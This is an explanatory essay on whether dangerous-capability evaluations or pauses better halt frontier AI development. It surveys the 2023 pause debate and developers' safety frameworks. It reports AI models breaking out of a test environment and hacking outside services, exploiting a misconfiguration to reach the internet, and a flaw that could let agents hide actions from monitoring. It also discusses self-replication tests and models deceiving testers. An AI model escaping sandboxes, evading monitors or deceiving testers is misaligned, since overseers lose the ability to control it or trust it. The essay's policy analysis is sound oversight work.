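# Evaluations or a pause: which better stops AI development when it becomes dangerous

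## What counts as stopping AI development

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. People inside and outside those companies worry that a future model could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. People disagree about how to halt development if it becomes that dangerous. Some want developers to keep building, test each model for dangerous abilities, and stop when a test finds one. Others want a halt before any test finds a dangerous ability, because stopping takes time and tests can miss such abilities.

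The idea of a pause reached a wide audience in March 2023, when about 30,000 people, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause training AI systems. That September, West (2023) mentioned the letter in *Debate series*, which opened a debate on pausing at the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. He thought the letter was unlikely to succeed.

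Both camps talk of "stopping" AI development, but the word is ambiguous unless they specify which activity stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. The two statements are compatible because he rejected halting AI development as a whole but had halted one stage of it.

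### The stages of a model's life

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of data, which gives it its basic abilities. Pretraining is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Stopping development at this stage prevents the next model from being created but leaves every earlier model in use.

Anthropic paused pretraining for at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph of Amodei's essay in which he gives two main reasons. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. He also wanted better alignment, meaning a closer fit between the model's behaviour and human values. The pause does not cover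 smaller-scale research at Anthropic, which UA.News noted is continuing and will make up part of the lost time.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the pretrained model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, scores the results and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. OpenAI halted some of this work in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the month before, the company's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the two-week halt applied to the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The pause therefore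 covered only some of the runs in one stage of training. Stopping this late also leaves the pretrained model on the company's machines, where staff can keep running it and an intruder can still steal it.

The third stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work before or without public release. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments. Outsiders see little of this, and a company that stops here gives up the use of its own best tool. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference (running trained models to get output) with frontier models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

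The next stage is release to customers. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had kept releasing new models in the months before. Holding back a release keeps a model from members of the public who might misuse it, but doesn't prevent the model from breaking out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July.

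Finally, a developer can use a finished model to build its successor. If models begin to do this without human guidance, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Under an experimental policy, Anthropic waits 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UNN pointed out that the wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends, though Anthropic may lengthen it. This kind of stop is narrow because the model already exists and is barred from only one type of work.

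### Tests, scores and thresholds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In a hypothetical evaluation, testers want to know whether a model could copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control. They break the job into ten subtasks, such as renting a server, moving the weights there and starting a working copy, and give the model ten attempts at each. The model passes a subtask if it succeeds at least eight times, and its score is the number of subtasks it passes.

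The capability threshold is the level, set in advance, at which the developer says it will respond. If the threshold is eight out of ten subtasks, a model that completes seven moves on to the next stage, and one that completes eight triggers the response, even though it still fails two subtasks and so probably cannot complete the whole job. The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the level that is actually dangerous. A developer who wants a wider margin can lower the threshold to five, but would then stop earlier and perhaps unnecessarily.

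The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, so hurried testers may give a seven to a model that patient testers would give a nine. Lukas Gloor, a participant in the 2023 thread that West began, remarked that clever prompting or small tricks can sometimes reveal abilities a model had all along.

Developers set out how they will respond to an evaluation score in separate published policies, called frontier safety frameworks. The response may be a stop at any of the five stages, or extra safeguards with no stop.

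A threshold can also be based on general capability instead of a particular danger. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The measure OpenAI finds most promising, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which tracks how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words or word-pieces of a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten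 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, which is better. Because perplexity measures general ability, it could show that a model had become more capable, but not whether the model could copy itself or help with a weapon.

### Conditional, unconditional and coordinated pauses

A pause halts a stated activity until a set date or until a condition is met. A conditional pause begins only when a test result or another agreed sign of danger appears. An unconditional pause begins at an agreed date, event or computing limit, regardless of test results.

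In the 2023 debate, "pause" on its own usually meant an unconditional pause. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the invited debaters, told readers of West's thread that an undefined "pause" most likely meant a government policy of stopping training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, described a version in which governments would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Smaller models and new uses of models would stay legal or go before a regulator, so even an unconditional pause would let much AI development continue.

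Anthropic's measures of November 2026 are unconditional by this definition. No incident or test result triggered the delay to pretraining, and the 14-day wait begins whenever a qualifying model finishes training, whatever the tests find. Only the delay's end date is conditional, since Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, as UNN reported.

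A coordinated pause is one that several developers observe together, and it can be conditional or unconditional. The government ban would be coordinated and unconditional. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a conditional scheme in five steps. First, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Second, whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development. Third, other developers are notified and pause related work. Fourth, the capability is analyzed and suitable precautions are put in place. Fifth, developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

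The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes developers comply. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary, and public pressure pushes developers to do it. In another, the participants agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In a third, one auditor evaluates several developers' models, and all of those developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the evaluations and the pause.

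### Six links between danger and a stop

Stopping AI development in response to danger requires six things: a sign of danger, a judgement that the sign is serious, a decision to stop, an action to carry it out, a check that the action took place, and a rule for resuming. If any of these fails, development may continue or restart too soon. A good test provides the sign of danger and helps people judge whether it is serious.

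OpenAI's pause of September 2026 had most of the features of a stop. A research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, which OpenAI judged serious enough to suspend training of its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

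Outsiders have the most trouble with the check. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

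Checking that a developer has halted can be harder than checking its repairs, because its work moves between stages anyway. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the user Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might only have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers on to later stages of training, as it would have done in any case. The comment offers no evidence that this happened. Someone with access to the company's computing records could settle the question, which a public announcement cannot do. Amodei wants companies to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

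The main proposals lean on the links differently:

| Proposal | Sign of danger | Judgement and decision | Action | Check | Resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer tests and stops | Score at the threshold | The developer | Whatever its policy names | Largely the developer | Safeguards in place |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Failed set of evaluations | Each developer, a joint agreement or the law, by version | Developer and rivals pause related work | Varies with the version | Safety thresholds reached |
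| Computing limit in Astral Codex Ten | None needed | Governments, in advance | No training above the limit | Monitoring of advanced chips | In dispute |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None needed | Anthropic, in advance | No use of the new model in capability research | Anthropic, perhaps with embedded evaluators | After 14 days |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Ability reaches a threshold | Industry standard | No progress past the threshold | Developers demonstrate safeguards | Safeguards shown |

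An unconditional pause does not need an alarm at the critical moment, but someone must first decide that AI is dangerous enough to justify a limit and then where to set it. It depends mainly on the check and on the rule for resuming, and when to lift a pause was among the main disagreements of the 2023 debate. A conditional pause works only if all six links hold, and the first two must hold in time.

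Amodei's essay also mentions stopping but gives almost no details. He believes that AI can be built safely, and he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The sign of danger would be a change of mind at Anthropic. In that sentence, he doesn't specify a stage or a rule for resuming.

### The exchange of September 2023

In the thread that West opened, a commenter identified only as Otto argued on 15 September that the choice between evaluations and a pause is "mostly a choice about timing", because a pause has to follow if evaluations find that a model is dangerous. Otto had written on the subject with a member of the campaign group PauseAI. The next day another commenter, tommcgrath, objected that evaluations also produce information, and claimed that repeating them improves "our ability to stop".

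Holly Elmore, a pause advocate and one of the invited debaters, replied on 19 September with three questions. How does doing evaluations improve the ability to stop? What concrete actions will you take when an evaluation shows a dangerous result? Do none of those actions overlap with pausing?

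## Do evaluations only postpone a pause?

Otto argued that a dangerous test result must lead to a pause. If so, testing first only postpones the pause and leaves less time to organise it. According to Otto, the leading companies, with perhaps thousands of employees, have to stop themselves and keep their models from leaking. Governments have to pass laws and sign international agreements, and the public has to back them. Otto wrote that nobody knew how long this would take, so it would be unwise to start only "when the evals turn red".

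David Manheim, another of the 2023 debaters, thought it would take years to put a pause in place. He pointed out that a bill passed tomorrow might not take effect for months or longer. Climate treaties can take a decade or more to convene, and arms talks between two nuclear powers take years to begin and another three or four to finish.

Suppose that organising a halt takes 24 months and that a test gives six months' warning, which may be generous. If everyone waits for the warning before organising anything, the halt comes 18 months too late. If they start organising 18 months before the warning, the halt comes just in time, even though it still depends on the test result. The timing argument is therefore a good argument against preparing late, but it doesn't by itself show that the pause has to start early.

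Defenders of evaluations could accept this. *Aim for conditional pauses*, written anonymously for the debate by a researcher at an AI company, proposed regulation to impose conditional pauses, which a developer could end only by giving enough evidence that the feared harm would not arise. When Manheim said that treaties are slow, the researcher answered that they wanted to push for such rules immediately because rules take time to put in place.

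The researcher also thought a later pause would be more valuable. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study during it. People would be more willing to pause as the evidence of danger grew, so the pause would probably last longer. A later pause would also win support more easily, since it doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave a different reason for pausing early. He wrote in 2026 that a short pause in the past few years would have done little good on its own but would have made later pauses much more likely. There is little evidence for or against this. OpenAI stopped a second time within weeks of its August 2026 halt, but a new incident explains the second stop at least as well as having stopped before does.

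### Pauses with a condition attached

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and in 2023 people used the term for all such policies. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP, agreed with Otto that the two camps were close but drew the opposite conclusion. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he described a policy under which a developer may train larger models only if a set of evaluations shows that it is appropriate. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it. Hubinger advised them to get that condition written into RSPs and persuade governments to adopt those RSPs. Even people who wanted a full stop could pursue it this way, by setting thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

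One reader replied that the right condition was a much clearer scientific idea of how to build very capable AI without a large risk of human extinction, and that nobody could turn this into a test yet. Hubinger partly agreed. He thought testers could already do capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, but not concrete safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He admitted that his plan therefore needed researchers to work out how to do safety evaluations along the way.

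Two policies with the same condition can still lead to opposite behaviour for years. While nobody knows whether the condition has been met, a developer that pauses until it holds stays stopped, whereas one that continues until it reaches a threshold keeps going.

A commenter who returned to Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 found it mostly reasonable but thought that voluntary RSPs were not pauses done right, though RSPs enforced through regulation, perhaps international, might be. Hubinger, who now heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, still defends the company's policy. He told one critic that the policy clearly specified the next thresholds, for weapons and for automated AI research, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and found that it was below both.

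### What repeated testing buys

Tommcgrath thought the important difference was how much people know by the time they have to decide. After each round of tests, researchers can work out how someone might misuse a model, whether they can fix the problem, and whether the test itself needs improving. By repeating this for successive models, they learn how test scores relate to real-world harm before models reach the dangerous level. Tommcgrath was sceptical of much AI regulation but could easily imagine test results that would be convincing. Gloor made the related point that an evaluation can give lawmakers a kind of warning shot by showing them the dangerous behaviour in a controlled setting where it does no damage.

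This answers some of what Elmore asked. Evaluations can improve the ability to stop AI development by showing people what to stop and by persuading those with the power to order a stop. They also allow narrower responses than a pause. If tests show that a model gives useful help with biological weapons but find nothing else alarming, the developer can filter those requests and carry on.

Something like this has happened. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to devise RSPs in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the latest rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He has an obvious stake in the policy, but he also admits he is unsure the result was worth the effort. However, a filter like this is little use if the test shows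 a model trying to escape its developer's control. The remaining options then include withdrawing the model and not training a stronger one, which do overlap with pausing.

The record on persuading lawmakers is weaker. According to Karnofsky, requirements to have something like an RSP were, by February 2026, a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation that had passed or nearly passed. None of that regulation came close to requiring a pause under specified circumstances.

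Karnofsky thinks that he and others expected too much of the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger defences against misuse and theft because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between those two findings the "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. If he is right, tests may produce information for years without convincing sceptics, and may never provide a strong enough warning.

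In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), a critic had doubted that the scores measured the right thing. The critic had spent about ten months working on AI standards and had studied safety rules in dangerous industries, which begin by stating how much risk is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the expected rate of core damage to one in 10,000 years. A responsible scaling policy begins instead with a capability, such as enabling most people with a life-sciences degree to make a bioweapon. The critic asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could. Nobody can answer that without a stated limit on risk, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

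This criticism is right about what a score leaves out, but the proposed remedy is hard to apply because nobody understands how AI models fail nearly as well as engineers understand how reactors fail. The critic asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's third safety level would cause human extinction. Several answered 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. A regulator could hardly base a limit on guesses from a few of the critic's acquaintances. Even so, writing down the acceptable risk would at least clarify what people disagree about.

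### Multiplying the chances

Another commenter in the 2023 thread called the evaluation route "strongly inferior" because it needs more things to go right. People must still care when models become dangerous, the policy must still be relevant, and the tests must work. The probability that all three requirements hold is the product of their probabilities, each calculated assuming that the earlier ones hold. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this product shrinks.

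Say that tests detect the danger in time with probability 0.8. If they do, the developer's commitment to stop is still in force with probability 0.7. If it is, the developer acts on it with probability 0.6, and if the developer acts, its rivals also stop with probability 0.5. The chance that all four happen is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168,

or about 0.17. No single step is worse than an even bet, yet the whole route works only about one time in six.

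An unconditional pause also requires several things to go right, although the commenter thought it more straightforward. Governments must adopt it in time, enforce it and keep it going for long enough. If we invent probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 for these steps, the pause has about a 0.04 chance of success. With these numbers, it has fewer steps than the evaluation route but is less likely to succeed, because adoption is so unlikely. Even if enforcement were perfect and the pause lasted long enough, its chance of success could not exceed 0.10. The chance of adoption would have to be 0.4 for the pause to match the evaluation route.

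The comparison is slightly unfair to the pause because it factors in the risk of ending too early only for the pause. A halt triggered by a failed test must also last until the danger has passed. If it has the same 0.6 chance of lasting that long, the evaluation route's overall chance of success falls to about 0.10, which the pause matches if its chance of adoption is 0.24.

If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.168) × (1 − 0.042), or about 0.20. Other inputs give other answers, and some of them reverse the order:

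| Invented inputs | Evaluation route | Unconditional pause | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Adoption of a pause rises to 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Developer acts 0.3, rivals stop 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Adoption of a pause falls to 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Adoption of a pause rises to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

People who disagree about evaluations and pauses may agree about the tests themselves and differ mainly on how likely they think governments are to adopt a pause and companies are to keep a promise that hurts their interests. It has become harder to be optimistic about companies keeping such promises. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts how Anthropic, in February 2026, abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

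A commitment to pause can also affect the evaluation that would trigger it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of Anthropic's stated reasons for changing the policy was that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which could mislead people about the risk.

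A firmer promise may therefore make testers less likely to report danger. Suppose a developer binds itself more tightly, raising the chance that the commitment is in force from 0.7 to 0.9, but the added pressure on testers lowers the chance that they report the danger from 0.8 to 0.6. The product of the two probabilities falls from 0.56 to 0.54, so the tighter promise has not helped. An outside tester with no stake in the result would weaken this link. Softening the promise would also remove the pressure, but only by removing the consequence of reporting danger.

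### Does promising to stop later help or hurt stopping now?

The 0.20 in the example is calculated as if the two routes were independent. If they merely tend to succeed in the same circumstances, for instance when governments are already worried about AI, the figure changes little. It can't fall below 0.17, the chance of the evaluation route alone, or rise above 0.21, the sum of the two routes' chances. The figure could change more if pursuing one route makes the other more or less likely to succeed.

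Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who both supported responsible scaling policies, expected these policies to improve the chances of a pause. Karnofsky, who was then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He meant a global pause, backed by regulation, that also covered better algorithms and the production of chips for large training runs. He doubted that enough people would agree to it. But people who thought the danger remote or manageable could still agree that certain test results would justify a pause. Once they had accepted that a pause might be necessary, others could argue with them about the conditions.

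Christiano also thought that a durable global pause covering hardware would reduce the risk more than RSPs could. He guessed that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, which would still leave too much, so he wanted regulation as well. He thought voluntary policies would help bring regulation about by giving regulators existing practices to copy and by making serious precautions seem legitimate. He said he would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder.

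Critics disagreed. One replied to Hubinger that the odds of a moratorium depend partly on what people say about it, so groups such as Anthropic make it less realistic each time they call it unrealistic. For example, when Amodei explained Anthropic's new RSP on a podcast in October 2023, he called simply pausing an "extreme position" that didn't make much sense to him, although he had some sympathy for it. Another sceptic suspected that companies accepted the promise because it didn't require them to change course, and that they were betting they could argue, whenever the time came, that stopping was not yet justified.

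A promise can also reduce the demand for a law if people believe it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the RSP an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Someone who trusted that had less reason to campaign for a compulsory pause. Habryka argued that most of the field's people and money had also gone into evaluations and promises instead of talking to policymakers about slowing AI down. Others disputed his figures, and he conceded that he had overstated some of them.

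Christiano's mechanism has had time to produce results. Governments did copy the duty to have a policy from voluntary practice into law, but they left out the pause. Advocating an immediate pause did no better. One participant in the 2026 discussion with Habryka replied that it had got nowhere, while rules built around evaluations had made some progress. A campaigner whose group had worked for a conditional treaty, and would happily have accepted an unconditional one, saw no interest in either. All this fits a small effect in either direction better than a large one, but we can't compare it with a world in which nobody proposed RSPs, so a larger effect could have gone unnoticed.

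The harm would matter more to someone who starts out thinking a pause is more likely. In the example, halving the chance that governments adopt a pause lowers the overall chance of success only from 0.20 to 0.19, because most of that chance comes from the evaluation route. If someone instead put the chance of adoption at 0.5, halving it would lower the total from 0.34 to 0.26. A pause advocate and an evaluation advocate can therefore agree that promises to stop later weaken the case for stopping now, and still disagree about whether anyone should make those promises.

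### Low alarms and permission to resume

Some people in the 2023 debate wanted to combine the two approaches. One commenter suggested a low threshold, so that even rudimentary attempts by a model to deceive its testers would trigger a further slowdown. This would leave more time to act if the tests were late or the organising was slow. *Aim for conditional pauses* similarly suggests that a pause might begin once a model could complete ten or more of the self-replication tasks devised by METR, then called ARC Evals. Its author thought this would make the risk of pausing too late tiny.

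A low alarm threshold may make the developer less willing to act, as the grey zone shows, because a rudimentary lie in a test frightens fewer people than working instructions for a weapon. In the invented example, suppose a lower threshold raises the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.95 but lowers the chance that the developer acts from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance that the whole route succeeds is still about 0.17. A low threshold helps only if someone has settled the response beforehand and kept it modest enough to carry out, for example by delaying the next large training run and leaving existing products alone.

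The same commenter also suggested using evaluations as permission to resume. Governments would first cap the computing power allowed for training. Selected developers could then exceed the cap if they met strict requirements on safety and safety culture, used the extra computing power for alignment experiments, and showed through evaluations that earlier models of the same kind behaved well. Karnofsky's ideal pause in *We're Not Ready* is similar. Developers would take a small step when it clearly carried negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again, and the whole process might last decades.

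Manheim wanted a ban on very large models only until regulators had a working system for deciding which models were dangerous, and he accepted that the eventual rules could be conditional. *Aim for conditional pauses* argued that a computing limit is itself a crude judgement about which models are too risky. The two sides never settled whether the world needed the crude limit while it built a better one.

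If a developer needs a passing test as permission to continue, it must stop when nobody has run the test or the results are ambiguous, whereas a developer that stops only when a test shows danger would carry on. Neither arrangement protects against a test that wrongly finds a dangerous model safe. Permission also becomes harder to get as models improve. For a weak model, capability evaluations may be enough, because a model that cannot do harm is safe even if it would try. For a strong model, the developer has to show that it would not try, which requires the safety evaluations that Hubinger said researchers did not yet know how to do. Requiring permission before they learn how could lead to a very long pause.

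A cap that a test can lift also faces the same obstacle as any unconditional pause, since a government must first impose it. Developers can adopt the principle on their own for smaller measures. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could not show that the risk was low, without waiting for proof that it was high, but it continued to train and release models.

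## What developers say they will do when a test shows danger

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, the same day Holly Elmore asked what concrete actions would follow a dangerous test result. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have written similar frameworks. Most of the responses to danger in these documents are safeguards that let development continue. Some hold back a release, but very few stop training.

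### What Anthropic plans to do

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds, and for each one Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors ignore them.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. Anthropic plans to respond by maintaining or improving its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, which are AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exemptions from screening for trusted users.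 Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions, and guards the model's weights more closely. Because the company already does all this, it doesn't have to pause when another model crosses the threshold.

A higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the work. Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe.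 Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

Anthropic may cross a threshold without meeting the standard it recommends to others. In that case it doesn't have to stop, but it does have to discuss the shortfall in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

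Another threshold concerns sabotage by the model. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly do something irreversible to make a later catastrophe more likely. This is most likely to happen inside an AI company, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic plans to respond with a Risk Report describing the model's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring, and the remaining risk. At the last threshold, for AI that automates research, the company would log its work much more fully and get an outside review.

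None of these planned responses includes halting training or withholding a release. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, but both depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic (2026) says it also reworded the policy in April to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but no test result obliges it to pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Those two bodies need to approve the decision only if it rests largely on the marginal risk argument, the claim that continuing adds little risk because other developers will create the same risk anyway. If Anthropic concludes that a model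 its staff already use is significantly riskier than any it has analysed publicly, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy doesn't require staff to stop using the model in the meantime.

### When OpenAI would halt development

OpenAI does have a rule that stops development. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, where a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, where it creates an unprecedented danger.

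In biology, a model is rated High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help with creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful security flaws. The same requirements apply, and OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

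In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman says this requirement probably applies. The wording is unclear because OpenAI partly ties the danger to models that can also act alone for long periods, and doesn't say whether the requirement covers models that can't.

In the self-improvement category, a model rates High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. The only requirement specific to that level is better security. A High result doesn't stop training in any of the three categories, and it delays release only if the safeguards aren't ready.

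For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this pause ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be, but another passage requires sufficient safeguards to be in place during the development of any Critical model. If OpenAI writes the standard and meets it before a model reaches Critical, it never has to halt. In 2025 it had not yet written the standard, as Stein-Perlman noted, though it expected to update the framework in time.

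OpenAI also doesn't define "further development." The phrase could cover only the model that crossed the threshold, or every model at least as capable. Under the narrower reading, the company could stop work on one model and start training its successor. When OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level, in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* (2026) described the consequence as stronger safeguards during development and before release.

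OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't settle the model's level by itself. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. The group weighs the rest of the evidence and can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It then recommends safeguards, which it tries to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also considers what competitors do. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI says publicly what it is doing.

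These rules are changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers make in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

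OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that, by November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could go to customers. This is close to the permission to proceed that some people wanted in 2023, because a model can't move to the next stage without a review. However, OpenAI still carries out the reviews itself, and it says only that the reviews' determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group.

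### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for automated AI research, along with alert thresholds meant to give early warning of them. If a model reaches a misuse level, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before general release. If the available safeguards are not enough, the response may include putting release or further development on hold, but a halt to training is not automatic.

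Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is worded more strictly. Senior executives decide a model's risk level. Meta would not release a model rated High until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a model rated Critical. But a model counts as Critical only if it would uniquely enable one of Meta's catastrophe scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. With good enough safeguards, the model would therefore get a lower rating and Meta would not have to stop developing it.

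In its August 2025 framework, xAI mostly set limits on how a model behaves with its safeguards on. Before release, for example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. xAI also said it would temporarily shut down a system if running it materially and unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. A shutdown wouldn't stop the company from training another model.

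### Which responses overlap with pausing

Elmore's last question was whether any of these actions overlap with pausing, and some clearly do. The table lists the responses roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What stops | What can continue | Overlap with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Only the requests that a filter blocks | Training, internal use, release | None, unless release has to wait for them |
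| Restricted release | Most customers' access to the model or to some of its abilities | Training, internal use, selected customers' access | Partial: a pause of wider release if there is a condition for allowing it |
| Stronger protection of the weights | Nothing by itself | Everything | None, unless training or use has to wait for it |
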